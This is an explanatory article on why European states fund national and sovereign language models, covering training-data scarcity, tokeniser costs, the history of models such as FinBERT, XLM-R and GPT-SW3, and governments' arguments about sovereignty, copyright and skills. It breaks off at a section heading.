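# National and sovereign language models in Europe: why they are built, who pays, and what native-language training costs in English

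## What a national language model is and where a trade-off could arise

A language model is the kind of program that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. A national language model is one built mainly to serve one country's language or languages, usually with public support. European examples include BgGPT in Bulgaria, Meltemi in Greece and GPT-SW3 in Sweden. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes the uses these models' makers and backers intended, from school exercises in Greek to summaries of Swedish medical records.

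The large commercial systems can also write Bulgarian, Greek and Swedish, so a state that pays for its own model wants a better command of the language than they offer, control over the system, or both. Training on Polish text, for example, takes up time that could have gone to English, mathematics or computer code. The technical dispute is over whether this makes the model worse at those, which is an empirical question.

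### From text to model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats the process with more text.

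Researchers usually measure a model's progress by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over text held back from training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) report a loss of about 2.68 on English for models with 3 billion parameters in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

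Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Later training stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, reason and converse. The OpenEuroLLM consortium of European research institutions, companies and computing centres released *Prelude 9B*, a base model with about 9 billion parameters, on 3 December 2026. It has had no post-training yet, so it is no use as a chat assistant.

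Developers shape a model in pretraining mainly through the training mixture, which is the share of the text in each language, in code and in mathematics. Prelude was trained on about 10 trillion tokens and targets 36 languages, including every official EU language. Even so, OpenEuroLLM puts the mixture at about 80% English and 20% other languages, without giving separate shares for the code and mathematics also included. A European project uses so much English largely because more text is available in English.

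### How little text there is

Most training text comes from crawls of the public web. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large public collections contain roughly 35 trillion words of English, under 30 billion each of Estonian, Latvian and Slovenian, and under 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. English has over 1,000 times as much text as Estonian. The two collections draw partly on the same crawls, so the ratios between languages are more reliable than the totals.

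Bigger languages have more text, but still far less than English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection with 16 trillion tokens in English, 584 billion in French, 126 billion in Czech, 73 billion in Finnish and 3.2 billion in Basque. A ministry cannot order many more Estonian web pages, because the language has about 1.3 million speakers worldwide, according to IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin.

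If makers sampled text in proportion to supply, a model would see almost no Estonian. The standard correction is up-weighting, which means giving a language a larger share of the mixture than it has in the available text, and the commonest recipe for it is temperature sampling. With n_i tokens available in language i, the share of that language in the mixture is

p_i ∝ n_i^(1/T)

where T, the temperature, is a number the makers choose. At T = 1 the shares follow the supply, and as T grows they approach equality. Take a mixture of two languages in which English has 1,000 times the text of Estonian. At T = 1 Estonian gets 0.1%. At T = 3.3, the value Foroutan and colleagues use, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000^(1/3.3), or about 8.1, and Estonian's share rises to 1/9.1, about 11%.

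When Estonian text is scarce, raising its share of the training data means repeating it. Suppose 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Estonian are available, and the training budget is 100 billion tokens. An 11% Estonian share is 11 billion tokens, so the model is trained on every Estonian page about eleven times, but on less than a tenth of the English, and only once. Repetition on that scale risks overfitting, in which the model memorises particular pages and learns less about the language from each repetition.

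Text quality also falls when a language has little text, because developers need nearly all of it and can't discard the poor pages as they can with a larger supply. Native or fluent speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that about two thirds to three quarters of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and that about half of the Croatian ones contained debris such as navigation menus or truncated sentences. Debris also appeared in 29 to 43% of the English documents, but there is far more English text to choose from. When Foroutan and colleagues went from 25 to 400 languages with temperature sampling, loss on the languages already in the mixture rose by up to about 0.1, but it stayed flat when each language's share followed its supply. They attribute the rise to noisy text, which temperature sampling amplifies.

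### What a tokeniser does to a letter

Scarcity also affects how the tokeniser splits text. To build most tokenisers, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins it into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In most recent models, the vocabulary holds between 128,000 and 256,000 units. Common English words become single units, while words from languages with little text in the sample stay split into several.

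Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokeniser uses per word. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) ran six tokenisers over translations of the same sentences and found average fertilities of 1.23 for English, 1.76 for German, 2.25 for Polish, 2.78 for Estonian and 3.10 for Maltese. A vocabulary's contents matter more than its size. Llama 3.3, an American model, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese one, both have vocabularies of 128,000 tokens, yet the Ukrainian word for "entrepreneurship" takes three tokens in Llama and eight in DeepSeek.

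A 1,000-word letter from a public authority is 1,300 tokens long in a language with a fertility of 1.3, close to English, and 2,600 tokens long in a language with a fertility of 2.6, somewhere between Polish and Estonian.

| | Fertility 1.3 | Fertility 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the letter | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Price to write it, at 15 dollars per million tokens | about 2 cents | about 4 cents |
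| Time to write it, at 100 tokens a second | 13 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Letters that fit in a context window of 128,000 tokens | 98 | 49 |

The price is the list price for output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that Hakimov and colleagues recorded in July 2026. The speed and the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, are round numbers for illustration. For an authority that sends a million such letters a year, the difference is 19,500 dollars. A caseworker who wants the model to consider a whole file at once can use a file only half as long.

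The table somewhat overstates the gap between real languages. The Estonian for "in the house" is a single word, *majas*, so the Estonian version of an English letter has fewer words. Measured bills differ by less than a factor of two for most languages, and Hakimov and colleagues found a median premium of 31% over English.

Higher fertility also raises the cost of training, though by how much is debatable. Doubling fertility probably comes closer to doubling the cost than quadrupling it. *The Token Tax (2025)* gives the fourfold figure because it treats the cost as growing with the square of the text's length. Only one part of the computation grows that way, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its window. The rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and developers cut training text into windows of a fixed length anyway.

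### Where a builder can start

The most expensive way to build a Polish model is to train it from scratch. The team starts from random parameters and pretrains on a data mixture it chooses. It can design a tokeniser that keeps Polish words whole, and it knows every document in the training data. It also has to spend compute teaching the model what any model must learn regardless of language, such as arithmetic and facts about the world. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, write that such a run needs trillions of tokens. HPLT 3.0 does not contain a trillion tokens of French or Spanish, let alone Czech, so a team training from scratch for a mid-sized language has to fill most of the mixture with something else, usually English and code. Prelude took 1,024 graphics processors on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna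 that belongs to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers.

Continued pretraining is far cheaper. The team downloads an existing model, typically American, Chinese or French, and continues its next-token training on Polish text. A further 100 billion tokens would be a hundredth of Prelude's run. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained only on new material loses some of what it could do before. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes in text similar to the original training data but leaves fewer tokens for Polish. The team also inherits the foreign tokeniser unless it does the extra work of replacing it. This can be expensive for users if the tokeniser splits their language into many tokens. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text (2026)* reports that a 1,000-word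 Ukrainian court decision takes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4's tokeniser and 3,902 with Qwen 3's.

Some teams do no pretraining and only post-train a foreign model on instructions and answers in the national language. This option costs the least. Post-training uses so much less text than pretraining that it changes the way the model responds much more than its knowledge, so it suits a base model that already handles the language well.

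### National, sovereign, open

"National" describes whom a model serves. A sovereign model is one that a state or its institutions can run, inspect and change without a foreign supplier's permission, and projects meet that description in differing degrees. Politicians tend to treat the two as the same. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a new national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty", as Kayser-Bril reports in *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data.

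Prelude belongs in the last group, or very nearly does. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, reports that the consortium was still preparing the data from the final phase of training for release.

A Polish model made by continuing the pretraining of a foreign open-weight model in Poland is clearly national. It is also open-weight if the Polish team publishes the parameters. It cannot be fully open unless the foreign company publishes its own training data, because most of the data used to train the model comes from that first run. The model is only partly sovereign. A Polish ministry can run it on its own servers and retrain it, and nobody abroad can switch off the ministry's copy. But the ministry can inspect only the parameters and not most of the training data, the foreign licence may restrict some uses, and the next version depends on the foreign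 company releasing another base model.

A German team that trains a German model from scratch in Munich on American chips controls the data, code and parameters, and can publish all of them or none. The model can be sovereign even if the team keeps them secret. An American export rule could stop the team from buying chips to train a successor, but the finished model would still run on any suitable hardware, including chips the team already has. The German state therefore has a strong claim to sovereignty over this model, but a weaker claim to sovereignty over its ability to make the next one.

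### What could be traded for what

"Trade-off" covers several different losses in this field, and evidence about one of them often gets used to settle another.

The most familiar trade-off is that the model scores lower on English tests than it would have without the Polish text. To show this, a team needs to compare it with a model of the same size, trained for the same computing time and in the same way except for the Polish text. Few projects can afford to train this second model. Lower English scores than a large commercial system's are not evidence of the loss, since the commercial system probably had many times the computing power.

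A model can lose general ability, meaning reasoning, code and mathematics, separately from its English. Code and mathematics have their own shares of the training data, so if a team mixes English news but no code back into that data, the model may keep its English but become worse at programming. The two losses are easy to confuse because many reasoning tests are in English.

The remaining loss is in the national language. Tokens that a team uses to protect English are not available for Polish, and the Polish score may be lower as a result. With 80% English, Prelude had about 2 trillion tokens left for all its other languages. Only a second training run could show whether those languages would have done better with 4 trillion. A government that set out to get good Polish might mind this loss more than losing a point or two in English.

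How much these choices force a trade-off between languages depends on the compute budget. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The model's size and the available supercomputer time therefore determine how many tokens a team can train on, and the languages have to share that total. Foroutan and colleagues tested both a fixed total and one that grew as English was added. In the first series of experiments, they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so raising English from 40% to 60% cut the other 29 languages from 60 billion tokens to 40 billion. In the second, they held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, which brought English to 60% of the mixture.

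In the second series, the languages may still compete for the model's fixed number of parameters. Researchers call the resulting decline in performance as languages are added the curse of multilinguality. But one language no longer has to lose training tokens for another to gain them. Training takes more computing instead, with 225 billion tokens requiring two and a half times as much as 90 billion. Adding text is also easier for English than for Estonian. A team with more computing time can always find more English text, but once it has used the Estonian web, it can only repeat that text, translate other text into Estonian, or look for text that was never online.

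## The first national models and the belief that languages compete, 2018 to 2022

European researchers were complaining about the shortage of text and software for most of the continent's languages long before anyone could build a chatbot. In 2010 META-NET, a network of research centres with European Commission funding, began a survey of 30 languages with more than 200 experts. They graded support for each language in machine translation, speech, text analysis and basic resources such as dictionaries and text collections, on a five-point scale from excellent to weak or none. META-NET published the results in 2012 as a series of white papers. The press release by Rehm and Uszkoreit (2012), *At Least 21 European Languages in Danger of Digital Extinction*, described support for 21 of the 30 as "non-existent" or "weak" at best. A language faces digital extinction when people still speak it at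 home but stop using it on computers and phones because too little software supports it.

Two years later Rehm, Uszkoreit and colleagues, in *An Update and Extension of the META-NET Study*, extended the comparison to 47 languages and concluded that the gap kept widening. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the 17 new languages included Breton, Friulian and Scots, which would have widened the spread even if nothing had changed since 2012. Their economic argument is more convincing. Companies have no business case for advanced technology in a language with few speakers, so public bodies have to pay for it if anyone does.

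A few European countries were already funding language resources and technology before 2018. Kayser-Bril reports that Slovakia had spent about €30,000 a year on a national text collection since 2002, and that Spain launched a €90 million language technology project in 2015.

### Parliament asks for a programme

The European Parliament took up the campaign in *Language equality in the digital age*, a resolution it passed on 11 September 2018 by 592 votes to 45. Parliament blamed Europe's lag on fragmented markets, thin funding and poorly coordinated research, and complained that the non-European companies dominating the market did not address the needs of a multilingual continent. It asked the Commission for a large, long-term funding programme and for a definition of the minimum resources every European language should have. It listed data sets, lexicons, speech recordings, translation memories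 and encyclopaedic content as examples of these resources, but not language models.

The resolution did not bind the Commission, and Rehm and Way (2023), in *European Language Equality*, complain that no such programme followed. The Commission did fund a project to plan one, also called European Language Equality, which had 52 partners, ran from January 2021 to June 2022 and surveyed about 90 languages. Rehm and Way's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Implementation Agenda for Digital Language Equality in Europe* reports that German, Spanish and French had about half the technological support of English, and that more than half of the languages had weak support or none. It also reports that the gap appeared to have grown since 2012, though the old scores were experts' grades and the new ones came from counting tools and data in a catalogue. All 30 countries surveyed had a national AI strategy,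 but almost none of the strategies dealt with language.

By now language models were central to the request. The agenda called for large open models for all European languages. It put the EU's share of the whole programme at €840 million over nine years. Language modelling would receive €195 million, more than any other theme. Each country would add €20 million to €50 million per language, with the highest sums for the languages that had least. The aim was equality by 2030, although the last projects would finish in 2032.

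### One language, one BERT

Researchers had not waited for the money. In October 2018, a month after the vote in Parliament, Google published BERT, a kind of language model that analyses text rather than writing it and that a university could afford to train. In pretraining, developers hide about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. A team then trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as finding the names in a news article. The standard version has about 110 million parameters, roughly an eightieth as many as Prelude.

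Google released one BERT for English, one for Chinese and a multilingual one trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Most Europeans therefore had to choose between using the multilingual model and building their own. Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues at the University of Turku compared the two options for Finnish in *Multilingual is not enough* (2019). They trained FinBERT on Puhti, a Finnish public supercomputer, using eight graphics processors for about 12 days per version, and tested it against multilingual BERT on the same tasks.

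| Finnish task | FinBERT | Multilingual BERT | Earlier or simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech, % correct | 98.2 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Finding names in technology news, F1 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| Parsing sentences, % of grammatical links correct | 91.9 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Sorting news by topic, 1,000 training examples, % correct | 88.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 |
| Sorting forum posts by topic, 1,000 training examples, % correct | 75.0 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
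| Sorting forum posts by topic, 100,000 training examples, % correct | 82.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when the model misses names or marks other words as names. FinBERT did best in every row, and in three of them multilingual BERT did worse than older or much simpler software.

Results like these persuaded people that a single-language model was better, and for someone choosing between the two in 2019 it was. But they don't show that training on 103 other languages had made multilingual BERT worse at Finnish. FinBERT was trained on about 30 times as much text as the Finnish Wikipedia used for multilingual BERT. That text included posts from an online forum, which probably explains much of the 30-point gap on forum posts. FinBERT's own tokeniser also split Finnish words into fewer pieces, averaging 1.43 per word against 1.97 for the multilingual one, even though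 its vocabulary was half the size. More text, more varied text and a better tokeniser would all have helped a multilingual model too.

The French model CamemBERT gives some idea of how much the kind of training text mattered. Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) built it at the French research institute Inria, the Sorbonne and Facebook, partly with French public grants. On the French part of XNLI, a test of whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, CamemBERT got 82.5% right, against 76.9% for multilingual BERT. The team also trained versions on only 4 gigabytes of text each. On XNLI's development questions, the version trained on French Wikipedia scored 78.3%, and the one trained on a random sample of web pages scored 81.9%. Using only Wikipedia, as multilingual BERT did, therefore lowered the score by 3.6 points even in a model with only one language.

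The same experiment produced the most encouraging result of the period for small countries. The model trained on 4 gigabytes of web text did about as well as the one trained on all 138 gigabytes, except at finding names, where it was 0.9 points behind. Martin and colleagues pointed out that their web collection held at least 4 gigabytes of text in each of 38 languages. By 2020 researchers had published single-language models for as many as 30 languages. The model in the experiment had 110 million parameters, though, and Martin and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for larger ones. It didn't carry over to the later generative models, which need trillions of tokens.

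The National Library built Sweden's model because it had the text. In *Playing with Words at the National Library of Sweden*, Malmsten, Börjeson and Haffenden (2020) describe how they trained KB-BERT on 3.5 billion words, about 86% of them from digitised newspapers. They used text dating back to 1945 to capture something close to "the living language of the national community", and added government reports and internet comments so the model would reflect more than educated prose.

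The text scanned from old newspapers contained many errors. The scanning software had often read the Swedish word *om* ("about") as *orn* and then corrected it to *örn* ("eagle"). The library replaced *örn* with *om* throughout, even in the few places where *örn* was right. Including fixes for similar errors, it made 13 million corrections.

KB-BERT scored 0.927 out of 1 at finding names, against 0.906 for multilingual BERT, which covered 104 languages. The Swedish Public Employment Service had trained its own Swedish BERT on a fraction of the library's text, and it scored 0.876. A single-language model with too little text could therefore do worse than a multilingual one.

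The lead over multilingual models has since narrowed. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) describes the Turku group's newer models as "competitive with, or superior to" multilingual ones, a more modest claim than FinBERT's wins on every test.

### A hundred languages in one model

The idea that languages compete inside a model comes largely from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, a November 2019 paper by Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook. It presented XLM-R, a BERT-type model with 550 million parameters that covers 100 languages. The researchers trained it on about 2.5 terabytes of web text instead of Wikipedia. To help the smaller languages, they used one web crawl for English and twelve for every other language, then sampled the smaller languages more often than their share of the text (temperature sampling at T = 3.3).

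Before training XLM-R, its developers experimented with smaller models, about the size of BERT. They trained these on Wikipedia in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages, always including English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They then measured the models' accuracy on XNLI.

When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of training languages from 7 to 15, scores improved, most of all in Swahili and Urdu. These two languages have little training text and benefited from what the model learned in other languages, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Beyond 15 languages, scores fell in every language tested. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this decline the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to the model's fixed capacity.

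If that is right, adding languages should reduce a larger model's accuracy less. To test this, they widened the model, raising the number of values that represent each token from 768 to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one. The 100-language model still lagged, which they attributed to the vocabulary, because it had stayed at 150,000 tokens while the number of languages grew from seven to 100. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the model to keep its total size constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Some of the curse was therefore a tokeniser problem, which a builder can fix without dropping any language.

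Another reason to doubt the capacity explanation is that adding languages also reduced the share of training examples in each of the original seven, and these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of limited capacity. The models were also tiny by later standards, and studies with larger models and better controls have since revised the finding.

The same paper contains evidence that training one model on several languages reduced accuracy only slightly. Conneau and colleagues trained seven single-language BERTs and one seven-language model of the same design on the same web text. On the English part of XNLI, the English model scored 86.7% and the seven-language model 85.7%. When they fine-tuned the seven-language model on the task in all seven languages at once, using machine translations of the English examples, it scored 87.2% in English and beat the single-language models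 in all seven languages.

The full XLM-R averaged 91.8 on GLUE, a set of English tests, against 92.8 for RoBERTa, Facebook's English-only model, and 90.2 for the larger English BERT. Covering a hundred languages had apparently lowered its English score by about a point. Conneau and colleagues presented this as proof that one model could serve many languages without doing worse in any of them. The curse of multilinguality, which they had presented as a limitation to engineer around, became better known than this result.

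CamemBERT's lead over XLM-R could come from competition among XLM-R's languages or from CamemBERT's larger supply of French text. The standard-size French model beat the standard-size XLM-R by 2.4 points on French XNLI, but the large version led by only half a point, 85.7% to 85.2%. The gap would be expected to narrow in this way if larger models reduce competition between languages. But the standard CamemBERT was also trained on more than twice as much French text as XLM-R, 138 gigabytes against 57.

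### The first large generative models

OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model trained to continue text could do many tasks without separate training for each. It had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as FinBERT, which made a model of its size impractical to train on eight processors.

BLOOM was the first European attempt at that scale. BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. It has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 languages, so it was more a multilingual model trained on national hardware than a national model. BigScience trained no English-only model of that size, so there was no direct way to measure how much the other languages reduced BLOOM's performance in English. The closest comparison was OPT, an English model with 175 billion parameters that Meta trained separately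 on different text.

Sweden's GPT-SW3 was closer to a national project. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built it with the state research institute RISE (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, *GPT-SW3*, 2023). Vinnova, the government's innovation agency, provided funding. The models range from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. The team trained them on 160 graphics processors of Berzelius, a Swedish academic supercomputer, and estimates that this took 560,000 processor hours, equivalent to running all 160 for nearly five months.

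An earlier version had been Swedish only. For this one the team added the related languages and a good deal of English, then adjusted the shares. English made up 40% of the text they had collected and Swedish 26%. In the final mixture the order is reversed:

| | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|
| Swedish | 35.3% |
| English | 23.4% |
| Norwegian | 17.3% |
| Danish | 14.8% |
| Code | 6.5% |
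| Icelandic | 2.7% |

After tokenisation the training data came to about 320 billion tokens, so about 75 billion of them were English.

The team compared models by perplexity per character, the exponential of the average loss per character. A perfect model would score 1. At 20 billion parameters, GPT-SW3 scored 1.95 on Swedish and 1.99 on English. GPT-NeoX, an American model of the same size trained on English, scored 2.38 on Swedish and 1.94 on English. On this measure, the Nordic mixture made the model much better at Swedish and slightly worse at English.

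English tests of knowledge and reasoning gave similar results. Ekgren and colleagues report an average of 0.497 for their 40-billion-parameter model over 13 tests, against 0.489 for GPT-NeoX and 0.516 for GPT-3, and call the three more or less comparable. But their model is twice the size of GPT-NeoX, so their separate results for the 20-billion version allow a fairer comparison. On the ten tests in both sets of results, GPT-NeoX scored higher on nine and tied on the tenth, averaging about 0.49 against 0.46. Around a third of that gap comes from one test of what pronouns refer to, on which the Swedish model did worse than chance, so the real difference may be nearer 0.02. Even this comparison isn't controlled, because the two teams used different English text and different amounts of it.

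The largest GPT-SW3 was only slightly better in Swedish than Falcon 40B, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training data included about a billion tokens of Swedish. GPT-SW3 scored 1.92 and Falcon 2.02, where lower is better. Falcon was much further behind in Danish and Norwegian. A developer with enough computing power could apparently come close to GPT-SW3 in Swedish with very little Swedish training text.

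Small native models still outperform larger multilingual ones in some narrow respects. *SAGA* (2026) measured how often a grammar parser could handle the Danish that various models produced. The parser could handle the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 87.3% of the time, against 76.8% for Phi-4, a multilingual model more than ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 scored lower than the smaller version, so the measure doesn't track overall quality.

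Ekgren and colleagues acknowledged that the big companies' models already handled the Nordic languages reasonably well, and often better than a Nordic model. They still saw reasons to build one. Swedes could choose the training text and document every step, and the country's supercomputers were available. Above all, Nordic researchers would get a native-language model whose parameters they could download. The team also worried about power and capital collecting in a few companies. Organisations that tried GPT-SW3 gave the team a further reason, because they needed models they could modify and run on their own machines. The team expected that need to last, even if such models were slightly less capable than the best commercial ones.

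## Why governments decided to pay, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years several European governments agreed to fund their own language models. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO, the national forensic institute and the university computing cooperative SURF submitted a plan for GPT-NL in May 2023 and announced the project that November. Polish researchers started work on what became PLLuM, Spain made the ALIA family of models a central part of its 2024 AI strategy, and Swiss public institutions trained Apertus.

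Until then, campaigners had argued mainly for equality between languages. Governments kept that aim, but they also wanted to depend less on American companies, comply with European law, develop jobs and skills, and raise their national standing. Officials usually presented these aims together, though they require different measures. For example, a domestic server can keep citizens' data in the country, but it does not improve a chatbot's Estonian, which requires Estonian text.

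Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, describe the ways a government can obtain a model. Some of them worked on Apertus or on SEA-LION, a Singaporean model. Simplified, the main choices compare like this:

| | Citizens' data stay at home | Supplier cannot switch it off | State can retrain it | State knows the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model over the internet | No | No | No | No |
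| Commercial model on government servers | Yes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No |
| Foreign open-weight model on government servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Model trained from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in the last column, so an argument for training from scratch must be based on knowing the training text or on something outside the table, such as skills or the supply of future models.

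### Service in languages that companies neglect

In its 2024 AI strategy, the Spanish government wrote that Spanish usually makes up less than 5% of the training text of large models, and that it expected more than 20% in its ALIA models. It said that models trained mainly on English miss the culture of Spanish speakers and the differences between varieties of Spanish. The ALIA models would also cover Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, which are official alongside Spanish in parts of the country.

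If the complaint is right, models need more Spanish text, which a larger Spanish share of the training data doesn't guarantee. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. If 5% of those had been Spanish, it would have been trained on 780 billion Spanish tokens. A Spanish team with a 20% share would need a training run of 3.9 trillion tokens to match that.

The team doesn't have to train a model from scratch either. Poor service in a language is a reason to train on more text in that language, which a team can do with somebody else's model. The same strategy provides for both training models from scratch and continuing the pretraining of open models such as BLOOM, Falcon and Llama.

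The argument for public funding is stronger for Basque or Estonian than for Spanish, because companies have a commercial reason to serve nearly 600 million Spanish speakers. Kayser-Bril reports that Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources and Lithuania almost €10 million. Some basic resources are recent, such as the etymological dictionary that Estonian scholars finished only in 2013. If the Estonian state lets foreign developers use such material, it can improve their models' Estonian without training a model itself.

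### Dependence on foreign suppliers

At PLLuM's launch in February 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, warned against relying only on foreign, mainly American, corporations. "We risk losing control over our technological future," he said, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI model PLLuM now available to the public* (2025). The Dutch project had the same aim, and its partners called the model necessary for "digital sovereignty" in TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). Lu and colleagues list strengthening Switzerland's digital sovereignty and serving the public interest among the aims of Apertus.

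Lu and colleagues warn that a vendor can raise its prices, change how the model behaves or suspend the service, and that a provider abroad may fail in a disaster or cyberattack, just when the government most needs it. A US order in June 2026 strengthened the fear of losing access. But a ministry can avoid all of these risks by running a downloaded model on its own servers, whoever trained it. Bondarenko and colleagues report that Markus Lingman, a senior physician at the Halland Hospital Group in Sweden, valued having complete control over GPT-SW3, which the hospital group has tested on medical records. The hospital would have much the same control over any open-weight model.

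However, having a copy of a model doesn't guarantee access to its successor, and models become outdated quickly. Lu and colleagues note that the big companies often replace theirs within months to about a year.

The Polish government still worked with American companies despite its minister's warnings. In the month PLLuM launched, it signed a memorandum with Google on a "strategic partnership" in AI, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland launches Polish large language model* (2025). The largest version of PLLuM is adapted from Meta's Llama.

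### Privacy, copyright and the AI Act

Part of the privacy argument for national models concerns where a model runs rather than how it was trained. A caseworker who pastes a benefits file into a commercial chatbot may be sending it to a company abroad. Martin Vechev, who founded the Bulgarian institute behind BgGPT, told a press conference that the model keeps data storage and processing inside the country, according to Bondarenko and colleagues. This is true only if the model runs on a computer in Bulgaria, and a foreign model on the same computer would also keep the data there.

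The other half concerns personal data and copyrighted works in the training text. The Dutch government's *Government-wide vision on generative AI of the Netherlands* (2024) explains that anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Courts had not yet decided whether this copyright exception covers the training of generative models. The government saw a "realistic possibility" that developers were infringing copyright.

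In *GPT-NL*, two TNO researchers, Barbereau and Dom (2024), use this to argue for training a model from scratch. They argue that public bodies cannot use American and Chinese developers' systems because nobody can guarantee that those developers comply with Dutch and European law. GPT-NL would give public bodies a lawful alternative, because its makers would check every source and use text only from providers who had consented.

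The conclusion about training follows if the legal premise holds, because a ministry that downloads a finished model has no reliable way to remove a novel or a medical record from its parameters. The Dutch team also did much of what it had promised. It reached an agreement with the association of commercial news publishers, whose members are paid, and expected their articles to double its supply of high-quality Dutch text, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). But the team cannot retrain the model each time a publisher leaves, so it keeps paying that publisher until the next version comes out, as Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) explains.

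TNO, which leads the GPT-NL project, has a staff rule that weakens the case for building the model. The rule is "Copilot, unless", which means staff use commercial AI tools by default and GPT-NL where the data are too sensitive. Doubts about the training text of commercial systems have therefore not stopped TNO from using them, and a foreign model on TNO's own servers could also handle the sensitive data.

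Poland made a similar promise but had less to support it. In *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025), NASK, the state research institute that took over leadership of the project, said that PLLuM's makers had used the training data in line with copyright law or under licence. For the largest version, which is built on Meta's Llama, that assurance can cover only the text the Polish team added, because Meta has not published the text it used to train Llama.

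The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, gave governments another reason to pay for models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. The Spanish government thought existing models fell short of the law's standards for transparency, and promised that ALIA would disclose everything it could, from the training text to the models' structure. But the law also applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU, so any failure to comply is a reason to enforce it. A public model could help with enforcement by showing that compliance is feasible.

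### Skills and industry at home

Micky Adriaansens, the Dutch economy minister, said in a press release that it was essential that the country not remain "stuck on the sidelines" of AI (Dutch government, 2024). In *Is Poland getting its own DeepSeek?*, OPI, a Polish research institute that helped build an earlier Polish model, warned of falling behind other nations. Organisations that run such projects and ministries that fund them have an interest in this argument, but it does support training models. Lu and colleagues point out that the important design decisions, such as the choice of tokeniser, depend on experience and can rarely be worked out from theory alone. A team that only installs other people's models doesn't get that experience.

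The skill is also easy to lose. About 25 people in several organisations built GPT-NL, and Lu and colleagues warn that the departure of one lead architect can delay a large project by months or years. A government that wants the expertise has to keep paying for new models. Dutch engineers could learn the same things by working on a European model instead of a Dutch one.

Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University who has advised GPT-NL, argues that a country that only writes rules for other people's technology remains dependent on foreign suppliers. Such a country has "no negotiating position", she says in the project's progress report, which Computer Weekly quotes. This is plausible if the supplier believes the government could switch, but a model that civil servants wouldn't accept as a replacement gives the government little bargaining power.

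Spain had the most ambitious economic plan, and it dates from before ChatGPT. The *PERTE Nueva Economía de la Lengua* (2022) aimed to make the Spanish language a source of economic growth, with AI as one of five strands. Nadia Calviño, then deputy prime minister, called the language "nuestro petróleo" ("our oil"), as The Diplomat in Spain reported. The plan described Spanish's share of the world market in language technology, less than 30%, as too low. It also put Spanish speakers at 7.5% of the world's population, so the market share is weak evidence of neglect.

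The comparison with oil also fails because a company in California can copy Spanish web pages without Spain's permission and without making Spain poorer. Spain can control unpublished material, such as parts of the national library's collections, and the services that Spanish firms build. The 2024 strategy therefore promised small specialised models that would make such services cheaper to produce. But Spanish firms will build on whichever model works best for the price, so they will gain from ALIA only if it is good enough to compete.

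### Culture, values and national standing

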